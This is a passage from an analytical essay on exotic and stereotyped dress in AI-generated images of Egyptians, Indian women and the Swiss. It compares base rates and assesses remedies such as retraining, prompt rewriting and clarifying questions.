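The second column is 100 per cent divided by the base rate. The last two columns are the base rate raised to the 4th and 25th powers. If 80 per cent of these women wear sarees, four sarees in four pictures are unremarkable, but sarees in all 25 of 25 pictures would be suspicious at any base rate in the table.

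The sarees that appeared when participants asked for suits are much better evidence than the original four pictures. Nobody needs a survey for that prompt, because women almost never wear a saree with a suit.

Judges should be careful with the ratio when a feature is very common or very rare. If 80 per cent of women wear sarees, the ratio can't exceed 1.25, even when every woman in the pictures wears one. That looks trivial, although the model has left out the one woman in five who doesn't wear a saree. Judges can see the omission by also calculating the ratio for women without sarees, which is 0.

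Headcloths cause the opposite problem. Suppose that one Egyptian in 100,000 wears one at work, and that a model draws one in 1 per cent of its pictures of Egyptians at work. The ratio is 1,000, but most users would never see a headcloth. A report should therefore also give the difference in percentage points, which here is only about 1.

Occupations are easier to check because governments collect data on them. Glickman and Sharot report that men hold 44.3 per cent of financial manager jobs in the United States. White men must hold a smaller share, so images in which they make up 85 per cent of financial managers over-represent them by a factor of at least 1.9. Governments rarely collect data on who wears sarees, but researchers could ask a sample of women what they wore the day before and what they were doing at the time.

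### Four sets of pictures

The table applies the questions to pictures that show Egyptians in headcloths, middle-class Indian women always in sarees, Switzerland as a land of chalets, and people in festival dress when the user asked for a festival.

| Question | Headcloths | Sarees | Chalets | Festival dress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Requested? | No | No, and users asked for other clothes | No, prompt revision added them | Yes |
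| 2. Accurate? | No | Yes, for many women | Yes, for some places | Usually, but the details need checking |
| 3. Above the base rate? | Yes, far above | Very probably | Very probably | Doesn't apply |
| 4. In unrelated prompts? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doesn't apply |
| 5. Comparison group spared? | Yes, Britons and Americans | Yes, many Indian men in the same pictures | Largely, in the case of Americans | Doesn't apply |
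| 6. Used to rule or belittle? | Partly | No clear example | No | Depends on the festival |
| 7. What do people say? | One Egyptian interviewee objected | Focus groups objected | Stereotyped, but not demeaning | Ask about the details |
| 8. Who sees it, and why? | Worst in news and schoolbooks | Worst where it suggests that only men are modern | Rarely serious | Suitable for an event, misleading as everyday life |

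The headcloths are the clearest case of harm because they are inaccurate and persistent, and have no equivalent in the British comparison group. The answer to question 6 is only "partly", because Balfour defended the occupation by praising ancient Egypt and confusing Egyptians with their distant past, but didn't claim that modern Egyptians dressed like pharaohs. The argument that the pictures wrong Egyptians therefore has good support. The evidence of distress comes from very few people, and the effect on other viewers is inferred from experiments on beards and head coverings. None of this is an objection to a museum asking for a cook in a headcloth to advertise a children's workshop.

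The sarees are harder to judge. The garment is real and common, often a matter of pride, and plenty of Indian women wear one to the office. A bank could reasonably use such a picture in a brochure. The harm comes from the model's failure to show women in anything else, and from the contrast with the men, many of whom wore Western clothes in the same pictures. A set in which the men look like office workers and every woman looks traditional suggests that modern life is for men.

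A large distortion can do little harm, as with the Swiss chalets. Even if one Swiss home in five were a chalet, a model that showed every Swiss family in one would over-represent chalets fivefold, the same ratio as for sarees at the lowest base rate in the earlier table. But the Swiss raters weren't insulted. The distortion would matter more if a newspaper used the pictures to illustrate an article on rents in Zurich, where a cosy chalet might make a housing shortage look less serious. A developer with limited time should correct the Egyptian headcloths first, although Switzerland scored higher for flattening than Egypt.

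A model that shows people in festival dress when asked for a festival is following instructions, so the image isn't exoticism on the model's part. The model can still make mistakes, such as dressing a Swiss person in Bavarian lederhosen, and people who know the festival will notice them. The larger risk is that an editor will later put an accurate picture of a Mexican festival above an article about Mexican factories, which would be the editor's responsibility rather than the model's.

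### Dress that passes for neutral

A developer could get rid of most exotic dress by removing every cultural marker from the default depiction, so that everyone wears something like jeans and a plain shirt. But this would also remove the robes, sarees and headscarves that some people really do wear every day. The model would then treat clothes of European and American origin as ordinary and everyone else's as costume.

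One reply is that jeans are no longer Western in any useful sense. A student in Cairo who wears them is wearing ordinary Egyptian clothes, and calling them foreign repeats the idea that real Egyptians belong to the past. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks jeans make a picture of Egypt inauthentic, but it doesn't justify putting everyone in jeans, because the student's grandmother may never wear them.

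Matching the base rates avoids both mistakes. If 60 per cent of women in a given setting wear sarees, about 60 per cent of the pictures should show women in sarees. A model that always draws the most common option would show sarees every time, so the developer has to make it vary its choices.

Even perfect matching leaves some people out. One of the interviewees in *Exploring Representational Harms* belongs to a small Indigenous community in Bangladesh, and was disappointed to find nobody like her in 50 pictures. If her community made up 1 per cent of the population, a perfectly representative model would still leave it out of a set of 50 about 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰), and out of a set of four about 96 per cent of the time. Including it reliably would mean showing it more often than its share of the population. A developer may have good reasons to do that, but should then describe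 the aim as inclusion, not accuracy.

Users may also want to recognise the country in the picture. Clothes show it most easily, but a shop sign, a bus, a lunch or the view from a window can too. Anyone who knows Egypt will recognise it in a picture of a cook in a T-shirt making koshary in a Cairo flat. Viewers who don't may be unable to tell which country it is, and a developer who wants them to recognise every country immediately will be tempted to return to clichés such as the pyramids.

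### Comparing the remedies

Retraining for variety has the best evidence. AlDahoul and colleagues retrained Stable Diffusion XL on varied Flickr photographs of faces. The average similarity between its pictures of Middle Eastern people fell from 0.61 to 0.41. In the experiments on beards and head coverings, the retrained model's pictures lowered people's estimates. The similarity scores compare faces, though, so they don't show how much the clothes varied.

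Their other method lets a developer choose how often each race and gender appears. When the target was equal shares, the proportion of sushi chefs who looked Asian fell from 92 to 17 per cent. That may suit an advertisement for a cookery course but not a scene in Osaka. The researchers trained this version on Stable Diffusion XL's own pictures, so it could show more Middle Eastern chefs but still give all the men among them beards. Variety can also be inappropriate when the developer ignores the context. Kiden and colleagues cite Gemini's racially diverse Nazi soldiers, which came from an attempt to enforce diversity whatever the user had asked for.

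Rewriting a prompt takes fewer resources than retraining a model. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) compared pictures from original and refined prompts. The refined prompts often gave more varied skin tones and appearances. But the pictures for "furious" still showed only men, though of more varied racial backgrounds. A rewrite can correct one stereotype and leave another in place, so developers should check several features of the resulting images.

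Ghosh and colleagues recommend that generators ask for clarification. In their example, the generator tells the user that generators often associate Mexicans with sombreros, and asks whether the user would like to see them. This respects the user's wishes, but it repeats the stereotype to everyone who types "Mexican". It would also create a new inequality if users had to answer a question when they asked for Mexicans but not when they asked for Britons. It would be better to ask the same question for every country, such as where the scene takes place and what the occasion is. Ghosh and colleagues didn't test whether users would answer, and many people who want a quick picture would probably skip the question.

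They also suggest that users write more specific prompts, though they admit that this gives marginalised people more work. Warnings would probably help least with exotic pictures, given how Gao and colleagues' participants treated stereotypes they considered harmless. Generators made for one region are more promising. Ghosh and colleagues present pictures from Kalaido.ai, which takes prompts in English and 17 Indian languages, as an improvement, but they don't report scores for it. An Indian generator could also still favour the clothes and festivals of the country's dominant groups.

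The most sensible approach combines several of these remedies. The model should follow explicit requests about dress, vary its default clothing by occasion, and offer a few different pictures when the prompt doesn't specify dress. It should ask a question only when the answer would greatly change the picture.

Developers could test the result by repeating the experiment on beards and head coverings and also surveying what people in the region wear. The remedy would succeed if viewers' estimates moved closer to the survey's figures, even if their estimates for head coverings rose.
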